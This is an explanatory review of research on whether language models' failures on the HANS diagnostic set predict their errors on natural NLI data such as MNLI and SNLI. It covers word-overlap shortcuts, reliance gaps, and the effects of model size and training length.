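# Do shortcut failures on diagnostic test sets predict how language models behave on natural benchmark data?

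## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers design a diagnostic test set, also called a challenge set, to find out how a language model reaches its answers, whereas an ordinary test set measures how often those answers are right. The designers suspect a particular flaw and include critical examples that a model with that flaw must get wrong. Models with high scores on ordinary tests have often failed diagnostic sets, sometimes on nearly every critical example. What those failures imply for other text is less obvious. Diagnostic examples tend to be artificial, and their constructions can be rare elsewhere, so a model might fail them all and still deal correctly with almost everything its users type. Or the failures might expose a rule that also produces many of the model's right answers. Researchers can find out by testing the same models on diagnostic and natural examples and comparing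 the results.

### Natural language inference

Many of these comparisons use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second sentence, the hypothesis. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same moment. Similarly, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if the reader assumes that both describe the same sinking. Otherwise the pair is neutral.

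The dogs and the boats come from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, which introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs.

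In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI), which they built in much the same way. They replaced the captions with sentences from ten kinds of existing English text, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides, magazine articles and fiction. Crowdworkers again wrote one hypothesis per label for each sentence. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, plus 20,000 for development and 20,000 for testing. It is still in use, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) includes tests of current large language models on a sample of it.

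In both projects, four more workers labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label became the official one. All five people agreed on only 58% of the pairs, so a model's "wrong" answer on a natural pair is sometimes one that a minority of the people also gave.

### Shortcuts and the sets built to catch them

A shortcut is a rule that often gives the right label in a dataset but is not a valid way to do the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were in the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned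 positions. More test pictures in the original arrangement could not have revealed this, since a rule about shape and a rule about position give identical answers on all of them.

The best-known shortcut in NLI is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI fit this description, but only 0.2% of the rest, perhaps because workers who needed a true sentence deleted words from the premise. The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so the rule is right roughly 96% of the time it applies, but it applies to only about 3% of pairs.

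An annotation artifact is a pattern of this sort that comes from the way a dataset's examples were written and gives away the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers who needed a false sentence often used *nobody* or *never*, while those who needed a merely possible one added a cause or a purpose. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the sample hypothesis about the puppies contains a purpose clause, and *animal* and *outdoors* were among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses. These patterns don't make any single example's label wrong, but they make some words more common under one label than another. Shortcuts can also arise without annotators. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cows mostly stand on grass, so an image classifier can learn to detect the grass.

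Artifacts are properties of data, while reliance is the degree to which a model's answers depend on a shortcut. Researchers can show that a cue is available by training a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each example (say, the hypothesis without the premise). Even if this baseline scores high, a model that gets the whole example may not use the same cue.

To measure reliance, a diagnostic set needs shortcut-consistent examples, on which the shortcut gives the right label, and shortcut-inconsistent examples, on which it gives the wrong one. HANS, the set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built against word overlap and two narrower rules, has both. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", as the overlap rule predicts. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors",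 although the words are the same. These are templated examples: a program fills the slots of a fixed sentence pattern with words from a list. ("Diagnostic" has a wider use as well. The survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) applies it to sets that sort examples by linguistic phenomenon, such as negation or quantifiers, with no particular shortcut in view.)

The reliance gap is accuracy on the consistent examples minus accuracy on the inconsistent ones. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) calls the same measure the HEUR score. In a hypothetical set with 100 examples of each sort, model A gets 96 of the consistent and 30 of the inconsistent examples right, a gap of 66 points. Model B gets 65 and 61 right, a gap of 4 points. Both models have an overall accuracy of 63%, so that figure alone does not distinguish them.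 A model that always answered "entailment" would have a gap of 100 points.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret, since both a perfect model and one that guesses at random would have it, so the two accuracies should be reported with the gap. The gap can also overstate a model's reliance on overlap. If the inconsistent sentences happen to have harder grammar, a model that does not use overlap would still do worse on them.

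### Two meanings of "natural"

"Natural" data can mean the ordinary, uncontrolled examples in a task's standard dataset. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, have this sense in mind when they observe that most benchmarks come from text corpora and so reflect the natural frequencies of linguistic phenomena. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, use a stricter definition, in which natural corpora contain only text that nobody constructed or elicited for research. They call an expression from such text "attested".

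MNLI is natural only in the looser sense. Its premises come from text written for other purposes, such as travel guides, but crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses for the dataset, and the artifacts are in the hypotheses. SNLI is less natural still, because even its premises are captions that earlier crowdworkers wrote for a research collection. The label proportions are artificial in both datasets because each worker had to write one hypothesis per label.

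So the frequencies in MNLI partly reflect what people write on request. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that this method is why MNLI has so few pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would have the same shortage. If they are right, a diagnostic result could predict behaviour well on MNLI and poorly on newspaper text, or the reverse.

### What a diagnostic result might predict

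Some predictions are about the size of a failure. For example, if a model gets 20% of a diagnostic set's inconsistent examples right, a reader might expect it to get about 20% right on natural examples with the same feature, such as MNLI pairs with full word overlap and a label other than entailment.

Or the reader might be choosing between models and expect the one with the better diagnostic score to also do better on natural data. Porada and Cheung call this expectation the challenge set assumption. Rank agreement, which some papers call concurrence, is the degree to which two test sets put the same models in the same order.

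A separate prediction, about reliance, is that the model also uses the shortcut on natural examples, even those it answers correctly.

An invented benchmark of 10,000 pairs shows how these can differ. The overlap rule does not apply to 9,400 of the pairs, gives the right label for 500, and gives the wrong label for 100. On the diagnostic set's inconsistent examples, model A scores 20% and model B scores 80%. On the benchmark, both models get all 500 consistent pairs right. Of the 100 inconsistent pairs, A gets 50 right and B gets 80. A does better on these than on the diagnostic set because some of them contain another cue that happens to lead to the correct label. On the remaining 9,400 pairs, A is right 90% of the time and B 88%. In total, A gets 9,010 pairs right and B gets 8,852.

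The diagnostic results correctly predicted that A would have trouble with inconsistent pairs, but they overestimated how much and ranked the two models in the wrong order for the benchmark as a whole. A may still rely on word overlap, as the diagnostic results suggested. It could have used overlap to get all 500 of its correct answers on the consistent pairs, and its benchmark score would be the same.

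A cue like the extra one in this example appears in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can label those 133 pairs correctly by using a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap rule. The templated sentences in a diagnostic set can also mislead. If they are unlike anything in the model's training data, the model may fail on them because they are unfamiliar, and it may not fail in the same way on natural text.

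Accuracy on unaltered natural examples cannot show whether a model relies on a cue, just as more pictures in the original arrangement could not expose the star-and-moon network. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by changing only the suspected cue in an example and seeing whether the answer changes. Finding traces of the cue inside the model is weaker evidence, because information can be present in a network without having its full effect on the output. Belinkov and Glass describe a machine translation study in which a classifier could identify the correct tense from the network's internal representation of a sentence about 90% of the time, while the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

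### Why researchers build controlled sets

Natural data contains too few informative examples to measure everything on it, although doing so would be simplest. McCoy and colleagues found that 2,158 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. At that rate, the 20,000 test pairs would contain about 13 that contradict it. A model that got all 13 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and a score on 13 examples is too unstable for comparing models. A template can generate as many informative examples as needed.

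The trade-off was familiar long before SNLI. Writing about machine translation in *Test Suites*, Balkan (1994) distinguished test suites from test corpora. Test suites are usually artificial inputs that each probe a specific phenomenon, while test corpora are collections of naturally occurring text. She recommended suites for finding a system's deficiencies and corpora for seeing how it performs on real text.

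In *TSNLP* (1996), Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues described test suites of some 5,000 items each for English, French and German. They wrote that suites offer systematic coverage, control over the data, exhaustiveness and ungrammatical sentences, while the main advantage of corpora is that they reflect language as it occurs. To control the data, they recommended keeping sentences short, restricting the vocabulary and varying one property at a time. These measures make results easy to interpret but also make the sentences less like ordinary text, a drawback that Belinkov and Glass note for templates in particular.

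The XTAG Project, which developed a computer grammar of English, ran into another problem when it tried the TSNLP suite. The suite used so few words that one troublesome expression, *used to*, appeared 33 times, and the grammar failed every time. The developers found the suite useful for exposing deficiencies, but it did not give them the general evaluation that they got from parsing a corpus.

Test suites then fell out of favour for a couple of decades, possibly because large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced them. They returned as "challenge sets" with neural models, and the field has not settled on one kind of test since. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from four decades and concluded that the choice between typical and deliberately difficult test data depends on what the evaluation is for.

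Balkan thought that a suite also needed weights relating its items to the frequency of each phenomenon in some type of text to be really useful. With these weights, one can turn diagnostic scores into a forecast by multiplying the failure rate for each phenomenon by its share of the text and adding up the products. If a model fails on 80% of the sentences with some construction, and the construction occurs in 1 sentence out of 200, the forecast is 4 extra errors per 1,000 sentences. This forecast is reliable only if the model fails as often on naturally occurring examples of a construction as on the ones researchers made up, which only a direct comparison of the two can test.

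## Word overlap in NLI: the HANS test set and natural MNLI examples

Researchers have compared models' reliance on word overlap in constructed and natural examples several times, and the results have depended on which natural examples they chose. The constructed examples have usually come from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues released in 2019.

### How HANS works

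HANS tests for three shortcuts. The broadest is the overlap rule, which ignores word order. The subsequence rule predicts entailment only if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced" but does not mean that the actor danced. The constituent rule applies only if the stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which contains the clause "the artist slept" but leaves open whether the artist did.

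The rules are nested. The subsequence rule applies wherever the constituent rule does, and the overlap rule applies wherever the subsequence rule does. A model that followed the overlap rule would therefore answer "entailment" on every HANS item. To tell the rules apart, McCoy and colleagues excluded from each group any pair to which a narrower rule applies, so using only the constituent rule would not cause a model to fail on the overlap items.

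HANS has ten templates for each rule, five on which the rule gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. One template produces premises like "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers", which does not follow. Another uses the same kind of premise with a hypothesis that does follow, such as "The managers helped the senators".

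Two controls make the items fairer. First, the nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either direction. With a pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", a model could get the answer from the absurdity of the second sentence alone. Second, when an item depends on a verb's grammar, the verb occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant pattern. Otherwise a model might fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" because it was trained on *believed* only in sentences like "I believed the man".

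MNLI labels each example as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into non-entailment because they often could not tell which one applied. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a reader would probably infer that the actor did not, which suggests contradiction. They took the label a model scored highest and counted neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Merging the labels before training gave similar results.

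Merging the labels changes the scores expected from guessing. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that a model that picks one of three labels at random will favour non-entailment. It would get about 67% of the shortcut-inconsistent items right and 33% of the consistent ones. A score near zero on the inconsistent items is therefore far below chance, so something must be pushing the model towards "entailment".

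### The original results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) does not use word order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a grammatical parse. BERT, the most accurate of the four on MNLI, was pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

| Model | MNLI test set | Consistent: overlap | Consistent: subsequence | Consistent: constituent | Inconsistent: overlap | Inconsistent: subsequence | Inconsistent: constituent |
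|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's reliance gap averages about 85 points over the three rules, and ESIM's averages about 98. MNLI accuracy does not predict how the four models rank. SPINN has the lowest MNLI score but does better than DA and ESIM on the inconsistent items, perhaps because the parse it receives marks which words belong together.

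BERT's accuracy also varied widely between templates, which its averages don't show. Among the inconsistent overlap items, it got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with *and*, but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, and 0% on the passives. Given a premise like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for "The lawyer danced".

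Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, though three linguists averaged 97%. The 95 crowdworkers who passed a set of control questions averaged 76%, whereas crowdworkers in another study had reached 92% on MNLI. But those 95 had almost no reliance gap, with 75% accuracy on the entailed items and 77% on the others, so difficulty alone does not produce the models' pattern.

These results are for models from 2019 and earlier, but the BERT result is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering shortcuts in text classifiers, a BERT-base model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% (±9.8) on the inconsistent overlap items.

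### Why MNLI accuracy does not expose the rule

A model can always follow the overlap rule and lose almost no accuracy on MNLI. In the training set, 2,158 pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time it applies, and its errors would lower accuracy on the whole set by only 0.07 percentage points.

The two narrower rules are more reliable than the overlap rule. The subsequence rule is right for 1,274 pairs and wrong for 72, and the constituent rule is right for 1,004 and wrong for 58, so each is right about 95% of the time. Adding the negation shortcut, which covers 133 of the overlap rule's 261 exceptions, would bring that rule to about 95% too, if it caused no new errors. A model that combined the two would already label most of these pairs correctly, so training on them would do little to make it learn any grammar.

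The overlap rule alone scores 50% on the HANS overlap items and 89% on the natural MNLI ones. This difference comes entirely from the mix of items, since the rule gives the wrong label for half of the items McCoy and colleagues constructed but only about a ninth of the natural ones. A drop in total accuracy from MNLI to HANS is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves differently on the two. Testing that requires comparing the model's accuracy on natural exceptions to the rule with its accuracy on constructed ones.

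Natural exceptions are varied and sometimes subtle. One MNLI premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", and its hypothesis reverses the relation. In another premise, a woman is chagrined at a column arguing that liberal education reform has failed, and the hypothesis presents the columnist's opinion as fact.

The number of these examples depends on the counting method. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 in the MNLI training set rather than 261, possibly because it treats punctuation or word forms differently. That is still under 0.2% of the data. About 85% of the 727 resemble the HANS overlap items, and few resemble the subsequence or constituent ones.

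Non-entailed training pairs with high word overlap are rare, but they affect how models do on HANS. Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed training pairs by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell until most pre-trained models were close to chance, while removing the same number of random pairs caused no such drop. So part of the accuracy of BERT and similar models on HANS comes from natural high-overlap exceptions, which is some reason to expect models to behave similarly on HANS examples and these natural exceptions.

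### The same models on HANS and on high-overlap MNLI pairs

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on MNLI. They then measured accuracy on HANS and on the pairs in MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. RoBERTa-large has the same basic design as BERT but is larger and was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

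| Model | Test data | Entailment (%) | Non-entailment (%) | Reliance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2 | 12.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT-base | High-overlap MNLI | 96.4 | 82.5 | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9 | 56.2 | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | High-overlap MNLI | 97.1 | 93.6 | 3.5 |

HANS greatly overstated how often the models would fail on natural MNLI examples. A forecast based on HANS would have put BERT's error rate on the non-entailed MNLI pairs at 87%, about five times the observed 17.5%. For RoBERTa, the forecast would have been 44%, nearly seven times the observed 6.4%. Both models still did worse on non-entailed MNLI pairs than on entailed ones, which is the same direction of error as on HANS.

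The order of the models also carried over, since RoBERTa has the smaller gap on both sets. This is weak evidence of rank agreement, because there are only two models and RoBERTa-large is stronger on MNLI as a whole, so almost any test of English would rank it first. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) also shows that HANS scores vary a lot between training runs of the same model, so a ranking from single runs is less secure than the large gaps suggest.

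### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi and colleagues think that HANS exaggerates models' reliance on word overlap because of the type of feature it is. They distinguish types of features using two quantities from the theory of causation. Both describe how a feature of a text affects its correct label, regardless of what a model answers.

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns examples that have the feature and the label. Suppose someone replaces the feature with something else that fits the context and leaves the rest alone. PN is the probability that the label changes. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns examples that have neither the feature nor the label, and is the probability that putting the feature in produces the label. Let X be the feature, C the rest of the text, Y the label, and Y(X = x) the label that the text would have with the feature set to x. Then

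PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, C = c, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, C = c, Y ≠ y )

Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each feature-label pair. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so any feature that does not guarantee the label by itself is spurious to some degree.

A film's title is a spurious and irrelevant feature. A classifier might learn to associate *Titanic* with praise because the reviews of it in the training data happened to be favourable. But replacing *Titanic* with *Ip Man* in a review, or adding either title, almost never changes whether the review is positive, so PN and PS are both about zero.

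The word *not* is different. One premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. Removing *not* removes the contradiction, so PN is high. PS is low because inserting *not* into an arbitrary hypothesis does not always make it contradict the premise. A model should take *not* into account, and goes wrong only if it ignores everything else.

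Word overlap resembles *not* in that changing it often changes the label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing *actor* to *teacher* or *paid* to *liked* in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the pair neutral. A substitution that preserves the meaning, such as "An actor" for "The actor", does not change the label, but most substitutions change the meaning. Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace words in 20 random examples and labelled the results themselves. They estimated a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.7 for overlap, 0.8 for negation and 0 for a punctuation mark. With so few examples, the 0.7 could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, but it is not close to zero.

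Researchers can test whether a model relies on film titles by swapping the title and checking whether the answer changes, since it should not. Reducing the word overlap in an entailed pair usually should change the answer, so the same test would not distinguish a model that relies on overlap from one that does not. To test for that reliance, researchers have to keep the overlap fixed and compare pairs with different labels, as HANS does.

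When every word in the hypothesis must come from the premise, two pairs can have different labels only if they differ in grammar or in a word like *probably*. HANS includes passives and pairs such as the premise "Probably the artists saw the authors" with the hypothesis "The artists saw the authors". Joshi and colleagues say that such cases are rare in MNLI. A model can therefore fail an item because it relies only on word overlap or because it never learned how that construction affects inference, and the HANS score does not separate the two causes.

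One of their experiments shows that unfamiliar material can lower accuracy even when no shortcut is available. They trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with the labels balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. The model did poorly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially the entailed ones, probably because low-overlap entailments require other knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. When they repeated the experiment with a meaningless "!!" at the end of some hypotheses in place of overlap, accuracy was about the same with and without the mark.

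In another experiment they gradually erased information about overlap from the model's internal representation. Accuracy fell sharply on non-entailed high-overlap pairs, even though the shortcut gives the wrong answer on these pairs. The model had apparently been combining overlap with other information to classify them correctly.

### How much unfamiliar constructions explain

This account explains why a model might do badly on HANS, but not why nearly all the errors are in one direction. BERT got 100% of the entailed passives right and 0% of the non-entailed ones, although the premises in both groups follow the same pattern. If the passive had merely confused BERT, it should have made mistakes in both groups. A model that ignores the passive and answers "entailment" because the words match would produce these scores.

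The tendency to answer "entailment" also appears very early in training. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, gave HANS to a BERT model that had no training on NLI, by turning each pair into a fill-in-the-blank question. It scored 57.5% on the entailed items and 53.1% on the others. After training on a few dozen labelled examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. The constructions in HANS were no less familiar after training than before, so the lean towards entailment must have come from the NLI examples. (The untrained model was not good at the task, with only 42% on MNLI, so its balance does not mean that it understood the sentences.)

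The two explanations are compatible. BERT may rely on word overlap when an example has no familiar feature that indicates another label. Most HANS examples lack such features, while natural pairs often have them. Unfamiliarity would then determine how often BERT uses the shortcut, and the label it predicts in those cases would come from the shortcut.

However, the model may be using an invalid cue on natural pairs. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018), a pilot study for HANS, tested five older neural models on 88 pairs like "They heard the miners were prepared to fight" and "They heard the miners". The models got between 3% and 24% right. Most of the correctly answered pairs had a negation word in the premise only, as in "They heard the tapes are of no importance", where the negation has no bearing on whether anyone heard the tapes.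 After McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words, no model scored above 3%.

That pilot also suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary did not cause the failures, because McCoy and Linzen built the premises from new combinations of subjects, verbs, objects and clauses in the MNLI training set.

The same negation cue could have raised the scores on Joshi and colleagues' natural subset, which they did not break down by cue, but it probably does not explain all of the improvement. Suppose negation is as common among the non-entailed pairs in the subset as among McCoy and colleagues' 261 exceptions (51%), and BERT got every pair with negation right by relying on the cue. To reach 82.5% overall, BERT would still have needed to get about 64% of the remaining pairs right, compared with 12.9% on HANS. Other cues may have helped with those remaining pairs.

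HANS can also be defended without appealing to other cues. McCoy and colleagues built it for cases that the training data hardly covers, because they thought a test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot show whether a model has learned the task. Passives and sentences with *probably* are ordinary English, and MNLI lacks them only in the sense that they rarely decide the label of a high-overlap pair there. A person who knows what a passive means can handle one in any pair. By that standard, BERT's 0% on non-entailed passives is a real deficiency, despite its 82.5% on MNLI pairs that mostly lack such constructions. But on this defence, HANS deliberately covers what MNLI leaves out, so we should not expect its error rates to apply to MNLI.

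### Full overlap and nearly full overlap

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the overlap rule does not apply to many of the natural pairs. In HANS, every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, but Joshi and colleagues required only that more than 80% of hypothesis words do so in their subset.

Even one new word in the hypothesis can change the task. Rajaee and colleagues give an SNLI example in which the premise is about two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball and the hypothesis replaces *men* with *women*, so 11 of the 12 words overlap. A model can label this pair correctly without grammar by using the new word and its contrast with *men*. A hypothesis with full overlap has no new word that the model could use this way.

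Rajaee and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by training BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and testing them on all of SNLI, with the pairs sorted by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. Accuracies are in percent.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
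| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Over 0 to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

BERT's reliance gap falls from 86 points at full overlap to 10 points just below full overlap. BERT scores 83.0% on non-entailed pairs with nearly full overlap, close to the 82.5% that Joshi and colleagues found on MNLI. This suggests that their subset consisted mainly of pairs with at least one new word. Another count by Rajaee and colleagues supports this. They examined 66,000 MNLI training pairs that a simple model had failed to learn or had learned and then forgotten. These included 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap, of which only 782 had full overlap.

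BERT scored 13.3% on natural pairs with full overlap, about as low as its 12.9% on HANS in Joshi and colleagues' test. The agreement is less exact than these scores suggest, because HANS scores vary between training runs. Rajaee and colleagues' models scored 29.3% (BERT) and 48.2% (RoBERTa) on the non-entailed HANS items. For these models, the failure was less severe on HANS than on SNLI. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on both, but by 19 points on HANS and only 4 on SNLI.

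Wrong labels may explain part of this. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in its small groups, and non-entailed pairs with full overlap are a very small group. The overlap rule is right about 96% of the time it applies in SNLI, so there are more than 20 entailed pairs with full overlap for every exception. If crowdworkers mislabeled just 2% of the full-overlap pairs that are really entailed, those mistakes would make up over 40% of the exceptions. A model that correctly answered "entailment" on them would be marked wrong. Most SNLI examples are training pairs, and usually nobody checked the first worker's label on those.

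Such errors could change the result considerably. If half of the exceptions had wrong labels and BERT answered "entailment" on all of those, its accuracy on the genuine exceptions would be about 27% instead of 13.3%, close to its 29.3% on HANS. Under the same assumptions, RoBERTa's accuracy would be about 35%, still well below its 48.2% on HANS. Someone would have to relabel the exceptions by hand to determine how closely accuracy on them matches accuracy on HANS, but even the corrected figures in this example are far below the 82.5% and 93.6% on the MNLI subset.

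### Choosing natural pairs with an overlap-only model

Another way to find natural exceptions is to select the examples that a weak model gets wrong. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) proposed testing models on the part of a standard evaluation set that a model without access to word order cannot solve. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, applied a similar idea to overlap. They hid every word that did not occur in both sentences and trained a model on what remained. This overlap-only model got 56.3% of the MNLI development set right, compared with 33% for guessing. They kept the pairs it got wrong as a "hard" set.

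An ordinary model based on BART, another pre-trained network, scored 86.4% on the full development set and 79.7% on the hard set. This 6.7-point drop is small compared with the gaps on HANS. But the hard set covers much more than the overlap rule, because the overlap-only model had access to which words the sentences shared, and the set includes pairs with only moderate overlap. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to reliance on overlap, since pairs that one model gets wrong tend to be harder for others.

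Asael and colleagues also trained a model designed so that overlap alone could not influence its choice of label. It scored 63.7% on the full set and 65.6% on the hard set, so its performance did not drop on the hard pairs. But it scored 14 points lower than the ordinary model on those pairs, where ignoring overlap should have helped most. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' view that a model needs overlap as part of the evidence.

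### Low overlap and the opposite error

The lower rows of Rajaee and colleagues' table show a weakness that HANS cannot detect because it has no low-overlap pairs. As overlap decreases, accuracy falls on entailed pairs and rises on non-entailed pairs. When at least one hypothesis word, but fewer than a fifth of them, occurs in the premise, BERT gets 55.5% of entailed pairs and 96.7% of non-entailed pairs right. BERT's gap of 41 points and RoBERTa's of 27 are both in the opposite direction from the gap on HANS.

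Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias and note that it covers a wider range of overlap than the familiar bias. It would typically affect a pair like "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside", which share no words although the first sentence entails the second. People often restate things in new words, so this error could matter more in ordinary use than mistakes about rearranged passives. Three training methods that raised accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items left the reverse bias almost unchanged.

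It is less certain that the low-overlap errors come from a shortcut, because the entailed pairs may simply be harder. A model must handle several paraphrases to match youthful human beings around a flat surface with young people at a table, but it can reject a hypothesis about a woman beating eggs just because the premise has her sitting in a tree. In Joshi and colleagues' balanced experiment, RoBERTa-large did poorly on low-overlap entailments even though low overlap did not predict non-entailment in its training data. The confound that makes HANS scores hard to interpret is therefore also present in natural data.

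## Model size, training length and random seed

A model's HANS score can change by tens of points while its MNLI score changes by only one or two. Researchers have seen this with larger models and with longer training, which suggests that the models really improve in a way that MNLI doesn't measure. They have also seen it when they changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, so a HANS score may be weak evidence about a type of model.

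### Larger models and longer training on NLI

Bandel and colleagues studied word overlap in three tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned pretrained models (trained them further) on a standard dataset, then tested them on that dataset's development examples and on a diagnostic set with high word overlap. They ran every model six times with different seeds and learning rates, and reported the median scores after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after six.

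For NLI, they used MNLI and the overlap items from HANS. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI development set | HANS, consistent | HANS, inconsistent | Reliance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
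| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

(Bandel and colleagues print 4.2 for the last gap, but the two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

After one epoch, RoBERTa-large scored only 1.9 points higher than RoBERTa-base on MNLI, but its reliance gap was 71 points smaller. Training BERT-base for five more epochs raised its MNLI score by 0.7 points and cut its reliance gap by 75 points.

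The gap was similar for RoBERTa-large after one epoch and BERT-base after six, but only the increase in model size greatly improved overall accuracy. RoBERTa-large did far better than RoBERTa-base on the inconsistent items and no worse on the consistent ones, so its combined accuracy was 91% rather than 55%. With longer training, BERT-base gained 40 points on the inconsistent items but lost 35 on the consistent ones, so its combined accuracy rose only from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 53%. After six epochs it no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but its answers still barely distinguished hypotheses that followed from those that didn't.

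Training BERT-base for even longer may help more. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) mentions that fine-tuning it for more than 10 epochs significantly improves its performance on HANS.

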